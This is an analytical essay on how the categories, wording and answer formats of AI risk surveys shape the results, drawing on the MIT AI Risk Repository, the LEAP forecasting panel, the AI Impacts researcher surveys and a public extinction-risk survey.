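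The experts' comments suggest that this distinction was hard to apply. One expert justified a severity rating for dangerous capabilities by pointing to casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, an example that seems to fit better under weapons. Dividing a budget equally among the 24 entries gives the two risks a combined 8.3%. If they were merged into one entry on a list of 23, they would get 4.3%.

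Some other entries describe causes of harm more than kinds of harm. One expert argued that a lack of transparency has no serious consequences for society beyond those that other entries cover, and another called multi-agent systems "a catalyst of other risks". A panel could sensibly fund work on these causes, but if it treats each entry as a separate harm, it may count the same harm several times.

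Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that they placed each risk where it fitted best, so the 24 risks are not strictly a partition. But the Delphi study's supplement says the taxonomy was designed to have no overlaps or gaps, and gives this as a reason for choosing it.

The rubric had no column for harm to AI systems, so experts rating the AI welfare entry had to adapt the one on human and civil rights. Saeri and colleagues left the entry out of their main figures and warn against interpreting its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. An equal division among the 24 entries would still give AI welfare as much as weapons and cyberattacks, and would give harm to animals nothing because it has no entry. For subjects like these, the decision to include an entry can affect priorities more than the panel's later judgments do.

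### How splitting changes a total score

Scorecards raise a similar problem. A typical scorecard rates a company or an AI system on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. If someone splits a criterion in two without changing its importance, the two new weights should add up to the old one. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* cites research indicating that they often add up to more, since people tend to give attributes more weight when they see them separately than under one heading. Decision analysts call this splitting bias.

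A scorecard that takes a simple average is partition-dependent because of its formula. The table illustrates this by scoring two invented incidents, a power failure and a biased benefits system, using the severity levels from the Delphi study's rubric, numbered 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues did not use the rubric this way.

| Kind of harm | Power failure | Biased benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure damage | 3 | 1 |
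| Property damage | 3 | 1 |
| Financial loss | 4 | 1 |
| Differential treatment | 1 | 3 |
| Human and civil rights | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the other four kinds | 1 | 1 |
| **Average of all ten** | **1.7** | **1.6** |
| **Average with the first three merged** | **1.4** | **1.8** |

The power failure scores higher on the original rubric because the average counts three kinds of material damage separately. If the designer merges them into one and uses the highest of their levels, the benefits system scores higher, even though neither incident has changed.

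One remedy is to score each incident by the highest level it reaches for any kind of harm. Under that rule the power failure scores 4 and the benefits system 3, whether or not the designer merges the columns. But splitting a column can then lower a score. Suppose an accident destroys $60 million of property and causes another $60 million of financial losses. Each amount is "substantial" in its own column, because the "severe" level starts at $100 million. In a single column for all economic damage, the $120 million total would make the accident "severe".

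Counting the risks that pass a threshold has a similar weakness. The finding that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe depends partly on how the risks were divided. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. If they had split it into three risks, the count could have been 20 of 26 if all three passed the threshold, or 17 of 26 if none did.

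### The case for a fixed list

Despite these problems, organisations have a reason to share a list rather than each write their own. Slattery and colleagues point out that people already use the same word for different risks, and shared definitions make such differences easier to notice. "Privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens, so two organisations that both rank privacy first may disagree about what to do.

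A long standard list also makes people less likely to overlook risks. The frameworks in the repository covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the fault-tree experiments showed that people can badly underestimate causes that a list leaves out. A shorter list would have fewer entries for AI system safety, but some of those risks might then receive no attention.

Using the same list every year also makes trends easier to interpret, although the list can still affect comparisons between domains. If a panel gives privacy 8% of its budget one year and 12% the next, the categories cannot explain the increase, because they have not changed. They could still explain why privacy gets less than AI system safety in both years.

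Even comparisons over time require people to apply the definitions consistently, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way. The repository also changes as its authors add new frameworks. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* describes the update that introduced multi-agent risks. With money split equally among subdomains, that addition raised AI system safety's share from 22% to 25%. A panel that gave the domain slightly more money after the update might therefore only have been responding to the longer list.

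## A forecasting panel that offered three scenarios of AI progress

The students who judged the fault tree with missing branches had to put some causes under "all other problems". In November 2025, critics complained of a similar gap in a survey of AI forecasts. The survey had no category for people who expected very little progress, and no catch-all category.

The survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also organised the tournament on catastrophic risks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations make monthly forecasts about AI, and that the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public. One question in the first wave, in mid-2025, described three levels of progress that AI might reach by the end of 2030.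 The table summarises each description.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
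| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough to win a major prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | Cannot yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

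The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it that way. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more. Since progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, panelists were asked to judge which scenario was the best match overall.

On average, the experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. Their answers had to add up to 100%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Equal shares would be 33% each, so the experts as a group did not simply spread their points equally. Correcting for a modest pull towards equal shares would not change these averages much. If the linear mixture held with a weight of 20% on equal shares, the latent beliefs would be about 27% for slow, 53% for moderate and 20% for rapid progress.

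### Forecasting a vote

Respondents had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not the probability of each scenario. The institute plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030 and compare the result with the forecasts. Yet the LEAP report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario.

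A predicted share of the vote can differ greatly from a probability. The table shows three invented forecasters who all expect 23% of the panel, on average, to choose "rapid".

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| B | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| C | 0% | (not applicable) | 23% | 23% |

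Forecaster A's answer is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. Forecaster C is certain that rapid progress will not happen, but expects nearly a quarter of the panel to think that it has. Only forecaster B's answer equals their probability of rapid progress, because B expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that the institute uses squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the expected share. If it used absolute error, forecaster A's best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two results.

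A vote forecast works better when it will be obvious whether the event has happened. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The result will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might not know whether to answer 51% or 100%. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the best answer is 51%, which is also the probability. But people can disagree about whether AI has reached a scenario that combines research, novels, robots and cars, and the more they disagree, the less a vote forecast reveals about the probability.

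A forecaster who expects the panel to disagree can also give the same answers as one influenced by the partition. Suppose a forecaster is certain of moderate progress but expects 20% of the panel to choose "slow" and 20% to choose "rapid". The forecaster will answer 20%, 60% and 20%. The linear mixture predicts the same answers for someone who is certain of moderate progress and puts a weight of 60% on equal shares. The LEAP answers therefore cannot show how far the three categories influenced the panel, even if the linear mixture is correct.

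Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, with no reminder at the end of what the percentages meant. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later realised he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. On that reading, forecaster A would answer 10% and forecaster B 23%. If other panellists made similar mistakes, the published average combines answers to different questions.

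### The missing low category

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, calling even the slow one extremely ambitious and "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A forecaster who expected AI to stagnate had to choose among three descriptions of substantial progress.

Bouchard's evidence included a Metaculus forecast that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032, after the slow scenario's deadline. But the slow scenario sets a lower standard, which weakens the comparison. It requires robots to do only a few chores in some homes, with a consistent layout and occasional human help. Robots could meet that standard years before they are reliable and general.

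The three scenarios technically cover every outcome, because stagnation is closer to slow progress than to the other two. A forecaster who expects stagnation can answer correctly by choosing "slow". But a reader may take that answer as a prediction that AI will reach the abilities in the slow scenario. An expert who sees a 10% chance of stagnation and a 17% chance of slow progress would put 27% on "slow". The reader may then think the expert is certain that AI will at least reach the slow scenario, when the expert gives this only a 90% chance.

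A fourth scenario would separate the two groups, and it might also change the other answers. The table shows the linear mixture's predictions with a weight of 20% if the form asked directly for probabilities.

| Scenario | Latent belief | Reported on the three-scenario form | Reported on a four-scenario form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | (included in "slow") | 13% |
| Slow progress | 17% | 28% | 19% |
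| Moderate progress | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| Rapid progress | 20% | 23% | 21% |

Most of the drop in "slow" is relabelling, because stagnation now has its own category. Partition dependence accounts for the smaller changes. The equal share falls from 33% to 25%, so moderate and rapid progress each lose a little under two percentage points, and the two low categories together gain what they lose. If the equal share had a weight of 50%, moderate and rapid progress would each lose about four points.

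The effect could be larger if respondents treated the list as a hint. They might assume that the institute's experts had put the most likely outcome in the middle, or that AI would almost certainly reach the scenario labelled "slow". Adding a stagnation scenario would then change what they inferred from the list. No one has compared the two forms in a split-ballot test, so these are only predictions from the laboratory research.

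### The institute's response

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's lead author, replied in a personal capacity in the comments on Bouchard's post. Murphy pointed out that "best matching" allows for progress slower than the slow scenario, and thought the panel could understand this. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. The question was not meant to capture the extremes, which Murphy thought other LEAP questions covered better. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025.

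Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, agreed that the form could have included an option for progress below all three scenarios, but he doubted that its absence had mattered much. He argued that if most experts had thought even the slow scenario would be very hard to reach, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard answered that one could defend almost any result this way. If the experts had given the slow scenario 95%, one could say the wording had obviously not swayed them. Bouchard is right that answers to a single version of the form cannot measure the effect of its wording. Tereick's argument makes it less likely that most of the panel privately expected stagnation, but it cannot rule out that the wording shifted the answers by a few percentage points.

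By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the LEAP report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This correction removed the claim about probability, but it could not show what the experts believed about AI progress.

According to titotal, the institute had two main reasons for asking about a future vote. First, it wants to check how accurate different groups of forecasters are, and a vote gives a definite result to score them against, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. Second, it trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger, another LEAP report author, gave the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking this person what other experts will say can still produce useful information.

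The second reason is less convincing for a single question. As titotal points out, a forecaster may expect half the panel to choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or because they think the panel will answer at random. To tell these views apart, titotal suggests asking experts for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice. Experts would also predict what share of the panel would agree with them if progress were rapid. Only the first question would have no definite result to score against.

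### How the scenarios looked by late 2026

AI developed quickly after the panel answered, and by late 2026 it had met or passed several of the slow scenario's standards for work done on a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at a success rate of 80%. By December, leading AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which roughly meets the slow scenario's standard of half of all eight-hour jobs. The moderate scenario's standard is considerably higher, at almost all jobs of up to five days.

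By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, going beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. But success in software and mathematics does not show whether AI has met the scenario's standards for household robots, which were the focus of Bouchard's comparison with other forecasts.

The slow scenario therefore turned out much less ambitious than Bouchard thought, at least for intellectual work. But the criticism of the form does not depend on Bouchard's forecast being right. A survey should record what its respondents believe, including beliefs that later prove wrong. In mid-2025, an expert who expected stagnation had no separate option to choose. The missing category would matter less in a new survey, because few people can expect AI to fall short of abilities it already has.

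### What later surveys changed

The institute kept using the three scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, in which participants judged which scenario an expert panel would consider the best match. Economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress.

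These economists gave rapid progress much less than the 23% it received in the first LEAP wave. Both forms had the same three categories, so the categories cannot explain the difference, which could come from the people, the date or the instructions. Under the new instructions, participants had to consider both how capable AI would be and how much the experts might disagree about it. Participants also saw preliminary LEAP averages of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%, and some may have anchored on them. Karger and colleagues still describe the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, which again makes it easy to confuse a panel's future judgment with the event itself.

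In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered questions about the same three scenarios, and the median expert gave rapid progress 20%. Later surveys also asked panellists to make other forecasts assuming a given scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their predictions of life satisfaction under different levels of AI progress. They did not have to divide 100% among the scenarios, so a tendency towards equal shares could not directly affect their answers. But if the slowest scenario already assumes substantial progress, the survey did not measure what experts expect from stagnation in AI.

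In the eighth LEAP wave, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts when a rapid scenario would arrive and how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put this probability at 80%. The median answer for the year it would happen, if it did, was 2050. The probability question still concerns a vote, but experts give the chance of a definite result instead of estimating the size of the vote. This avoids confusing a share with a probability, though an expert's answer still depends on how well they expect the panel to recognise AGI.

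That wave also repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Its six levels run from 5, a commercially successful invention such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, an event comparable to the rise of humans. In 2025, experts gave the top two levels a combined 32%, almost exactly the two sixths that an equal split would give. But they did not split their points equally, because they gave the two lowest levels only 15%. Among experts who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The levels had not changed, so this rise is better evidence of a change in opinion than either average is of the experts' latent beliefs.

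### Forecasts without printed categories

On most LEAP questions, respondents give their own numbers instead of choosing from ranges. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Experts were to give a middle estimate they considered as likely to be too high as too low, a low estimate that the true figure had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. The median expert gave 18% as the middle estimate and 9% as the low one.

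This format, known as quantile elicitation, has no printed categories for forecasters to spread probability across. It also lets a forecaster who expects stagnation give a figure close to today's level. But it does not prevent anchoring. Respondents read on the form that AI assisted 2% of work hours, while a later version of the same research implied about 4%. Someone who expected AI use to grow fivefold would have answered 10% with the first figure and 20% with the second.

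A different advantage of the scenario question is that it asks experts to weigh many abilities together, so no single measure stands in for AI progress as a whole. The numerical questions are narrower. A forecast about work hours depends on how quickly employers adopt AI, and a forecast about a mathematics benchmark does not cover robots. The numerical questions therefore cannot show whether the missing low category distorted the answers about the scenarios. A more direct check would ask some panellists for the probability that AI will meet each of the slow scenario's standards by 2030, such as being able to do half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. If they gave most of these standards a low probability, the slow scenario described too much progress to be the panel's lowest option.

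## Surveys of AI researchers that randomised the question

Every LEAP panellist judged the same three scenarios, so the institute could not measure how much the form had influenced them. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides better evidence because its organisers at AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, randomly give respondents different versions of some questions. The survey therefore contains several split-ballot tests on AI researchers.

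AI Impacts ran its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and the journal version of the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also covers 2022. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 responded (a 15% response rate). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two venues (17%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the most recent results, from 2024, and its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecasts moved earlier again.

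The 2023 answers are already out of date as forecasts. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. By late 2026, AI had solved some famous open problems. But the survey is still useful for studying how the form of a question affects the answers. People who ignored the invitation may have had different views from those who replied, which could bias the overall results. Such bias matters less when comparing versions of a question, because the survey assigned versions to respondents at random.

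### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked one random group when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

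The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each event a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should not come later than full automation of tasks. Yet respondents in all three surveys forecast it decades later. The gap was much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of automating all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037.

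The way the questions divided time cannot explain much of this gap, because AI Impacts used the same two answer formats for both. (There was one small difference. A mistake carried over from 2016 meant that the latest date some respondents saw was 40 years away for tasks and 50 for occupations.)

The list of occupations is a more plausible cause. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation they named themselves as likely to be among the last. These jobs do not form a partition, since machines might be able to do any number of them by 2050, so the linear mixture does not apply. But one occupation that machines cannot do is enough to rule out full automation, and the list brings possible examples to mind. In support theory, unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers its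 judged probability, which here would mean a later date.

The later dates are not necessarily less accurate. Someone who has just said that surgeons will be hard to replace for 80 years would contradict themselves by expecting full automation in 25 years. The list may therefore have corrected an oversight that the question about tasks allowed, but it may also have anchored people on the late dates they had just written down.

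AI Impacts also asked the same respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the forecast for every task (24 years) than to the one for every occupation (93 years). However, progress in a researcher's own area may be a poor guide to jobs that require physical work.

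The two groups may also have been thinking of different events. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Suppose respondents gave machines a 90% chance of doing every task by 2116 under this assumption. Without it, their estimate would fall to 50% only if they saw a 44% chance of a disruption that prevented this entirely. Disruption therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

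Based on interviews they held while testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They also suspect that some respondents assumed full automation required adoption, despite the instructions. Specialists can read it that way too, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

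The method of combining answers may have widened the gap. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The date in the table is the year the average curve reaches 50%, not the median respondent's answer. If 40% of respondents think an event will practically never happen, the average reaches 50% only once the other 60% give the event an average probability of 83%. A few more sceptics in the occupations group could therefore have delayed its combined date by decades.

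A new survey could separate some of these explanations by asking everyone to assume that science continues undisturbed and randomly showing half of each group the list of jobs first. Without such a test, the gap shows that the choice of question matters, but not how much of the gap comes from unpacking.

That choice also affects the headlines. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years. AI Impacts left the answers about occupations out of this estimate and acknowledged that doing so was biased, because that question had produced much later dates in 2016.

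### Giving a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts also randomised how respondents expressed their forecasts. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and wrote how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half were given three dates and wrote the probability that the event would happen by each. The event was the same in both formats, so the answers of someone with a settled view should imply the same forecast in either format.

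In the 2023 survey, respondents who answered in years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who answered in probabilities reached 50% at 34 years, or in about 2057. Answering in probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Because the event was the same and respondents received the formats at random, this difference is stronger evidence that the question's form affects answers than the gap between tasks and occupations is.

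The widely reported date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally. Grace and colleagues used both because they did not know which was more accurate. Using only one would have moved the date about seven years earlier or ten years later, depending on the format.

A pull towards equal shares does not explain the direction of the difference. The question about tasks gave dates 10, 20 and 40 years away, which divide the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the 20 after that, and everything later. Equal shares would give each period 25%, so the cumulative probability would reach 50% after 20 years. A pull towards equal shares would therefore have moved the second group's answer of 34 years closer to 20. Without that pull, the answer would have been even later than 34 years, and the gap between the groups would have been wider.

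Respondents might instead have treated each date as a separate yes/no question, which would make the equal share 50%. The linear mixture then maps a latent belief of 50% to a report of 50%, so the date at which someone reaches 50% stays the same. Neither version of the model predicts a 17-year delay.

Some respondents to the 2023 survey may have divided 100% among the time periods instead of giving a running total. The probability that something will happen within 20 years cannot be lower than the probability that it will happen within ten, yet Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers, from 206 people, in which the probabilities fell over time. They removed another 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, all from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

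The same mistake can make a forecast seem later than intended without producing an impossible answer. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 20% chance of reaching the milestone in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the following 20. The correct cumulative answers are 20%, 50% and 100%, so the forecast reaches 50% after 20 years. If the researcher writes 20%, 30% and 50% instead, the forecast seems to reach 50% only after 40 years. This answer would have stayed in the data unless the same person had given falling probabilities to another question. The error would come from the printed dates, but not from a preference for equal shares. It is unknown how many people made it.

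Curve fitting could also explain part of the difference. A researcher asked for years gives the 50% date directly, but one asked for probabilities might answer 5%, 10% and 20%, so the analyst has to extrapolate to the 50% date. A straight line through those answers reaches 50% after 100 years, while a curve that assumes a constant yearly chance reaches it after about 130. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment calls.

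Another possibility is anchoring. Seeing a date 40 years away may make a long wait seem normal, whereas respondents who are asked to write in years see no dates. AI Impacts could test whether the dates influence answers by randomly showing some respondents dates 5, 10 and 20 years away. If these respondents gave a higher probability for the ten-year date, which appears on both forms, the surrounding dates must have influenced their answers. The test would not show whether anchoring or the new division of time was the cause.

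### Five outcomes and a direct question about extinction

AI Impacts asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The form gave "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Near the end of the survey, respondents also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances causing this, another about human inability to control AI causing it, and the third about AI advances causing it within 100 years. The table gives the 2023 results.

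| Question | People | Equal share | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 20% | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 50% | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 50% | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 50% | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

"Extremely bad" seems to include extinction and permanent disempowerment, so its probability should be at least as high as theirs, but its mean was lower than that of any direct question. Partition dependence predicts this, because the equal share is 20% on the five-outcome form and 50% on a yes/no question. If the latent belief is the same on both forms, the linear mixture reproduces the means of 9% and 16.2% with a belief of about 5.5% and a weight of 0.24 on equal shares.

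The fit is not strong evidence for the model, because a model with two adjustable numbers will usually fit two figures. The same calculation for 2022, from means of 14% and 15.7%, gives a weight of only 0.06, though this estimate is imprecise because only 149 people answered the direct question. The medians were 5% on both forms in both years, which suggests that people with higher estimates produced most of the difference in means. In 2023, 36% of respondents also gave zero to at least one of the two extreme outcomes. Under the linear mixture, they cannot have put any weight on equal shares, because any positive weight would have made both answers greater than zero.

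The comparison was also not randomised, because the same people answered both types of question, with the direct one later. Some may have become more worried as they worked through the survey. Others may not consider disempowerment extremely bad, as a reader suggested in a comment on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to judge "extremely bad" against either the four other outcomes or a single alternative, "anything else".

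### A narrower event with a higher median

In 2022, the median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for human inability to control AI causing it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction (a war fought with AI-designed weapons is another), so the second event cannot be more likely than the first.

This resembles subadditivity, except that a single part received more than the whole. "Inability to control" names a cause that respondents can picture, whereas "AI advances" leaves them to think of one. Support theory allows this, because a broad description can have less support than one of its parts. A pull towards equal shares does not explain the difference, because both questions are yes/no and so have the same equal share of 50%.

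However, no respondent saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the difference could be due to who happened to receive which question. In 2022, the mean answer was 20.5% among the 162 people asked the narrower question and 15.7% among the 149 asked the broader one. Given how widely the answers varied, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 12 surveys.

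Chance is a weaker explanation for the 2023 results. The groups were much larger, the medians were again 10% and 5%, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 surveys. The wording therefore probably had an effect, though a smaller one than the doubled median suggests.

The median doubled because many people round small probabilities to 5% or 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% for the broader event, compared with 51% for the narrower one. That difference of four percentage points moved the median from 5% to 10%. If people had given more precise answers, the medians might have been about 7% and 8%.

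The wording may also have changed what people were estimating. Some may have assumed that humans would lose control and then judged how likely that was to cause extinction. If a researcher thinks loss of control has a 50% chance of happening and would lead to extinction in 20% of cases, the correct answer is 10%, but the same researcher would answer 20% if they took loss of control as given.

The 100-year limit also makes the event narrower, but the mean estimate was lower with the limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%), as probability theory requires. A deadline restricts the event without suggesting a new cause, which may be why it did not raise the estimate as the phrase about control did. The difference could be due to chance, though, so it only weakly supports this explanation.

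Another randomised comparison found no effect from adding detail. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, on a five-level scale from "much less" to "much more", and gave everyone a definition with four examples. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, research on reducing bias in AI models. If unpacking the category made it seem more important, this group should have given it a higher priority. But among 1,329 people, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This does not rule out unpacking effects on probabilities, because respondents chose a level rather than estimating a probability, and four examples may already have made the category clear.

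### Whether agreement shows robustness

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, argues that the agreement between versions matters more than the differences. In 2023, three of the four questions had a median answer of 5% and the other had 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, whichever version they answer. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result did not come only from people with a strong existing concern about AI.

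This is a reasonable defence against some objections. If the 5% had appeared only when the question mentioned losing control, that phrase would be a natural explanation. The agreement also limits how much partition dependence could have affected the typical answer. The median was 5% on both the direct question and the five-outcome form. If people had believed the risk was practically zero and put a weight of 10% on equal shares, the linear mixture would have given 5% on the direct question but only 2% on the five-outcome form.

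Rounding weakens this argument because it can hide moderate differences. With a latent belief of 2% and the same weight of 10%, the linear mixture gives 6.8% on a direct question and 3.8% on the five-outcome form. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% would write 5% both times. In the entropy model with λ = 0.5, even a latent belief of 0.3% would produce about 5% and 3%, which could both round to 5%. The matching medians make a strong pull unlikely in the linear mixture, but they do not show that the typical researcher's latent belief is 5%.

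Agreement between the answers to the four questions is even weaker evidence about the effect of the response scale, because people answered all four in percentages. If using percentages led everyone to give ten times their latent belief, the answers would still agree. Detecting that effect would require a version with a different scale, such as "1 in X".

AI Impacts doubts that the scale matters much. It argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if 5% really meant a tiny probability, the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to interpret. These are good arguments against the possibility that people round a tiny number up to a whole one. They are weaker against the possibility that people have no specific number in mind, only a vague sense that the risk is low, and use the scale to decide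 what number to give.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the broad extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard about a book that argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. They offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of a blank box. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. This comparison does not settle whether the answer format affected the estimates, because the respondents also differed.

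That range was the fourth of the seven, so some people may have chosen it because it was in the middle. The list also offered only one option below 5%, which may have made very low estimates seem unusual. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, more than two years after the researchers' survey. Kestin and Soares had also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates, and the study had no group that answered the same question in a blank box.

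## A public survey on extinction that changed the answer format

AI Impacts asked for every extinction estimate in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried another format, but only on members of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, it surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

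The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different answer format. It showed them ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

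The estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed the notation and added the examples at the same time, which leaves two of the four possible combinations untested.

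| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The institute didn't test percentages with examples or "1 in X" without them, so the results don't show which change mattered or whether the drop required both. It also didn't have a group answer the original question a second time. People who get the same question again, after reading about lightning deaths, may conclude that their first answer was too high. The result is therefore a before-and-after comparison rather than a split-ballot test, although a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

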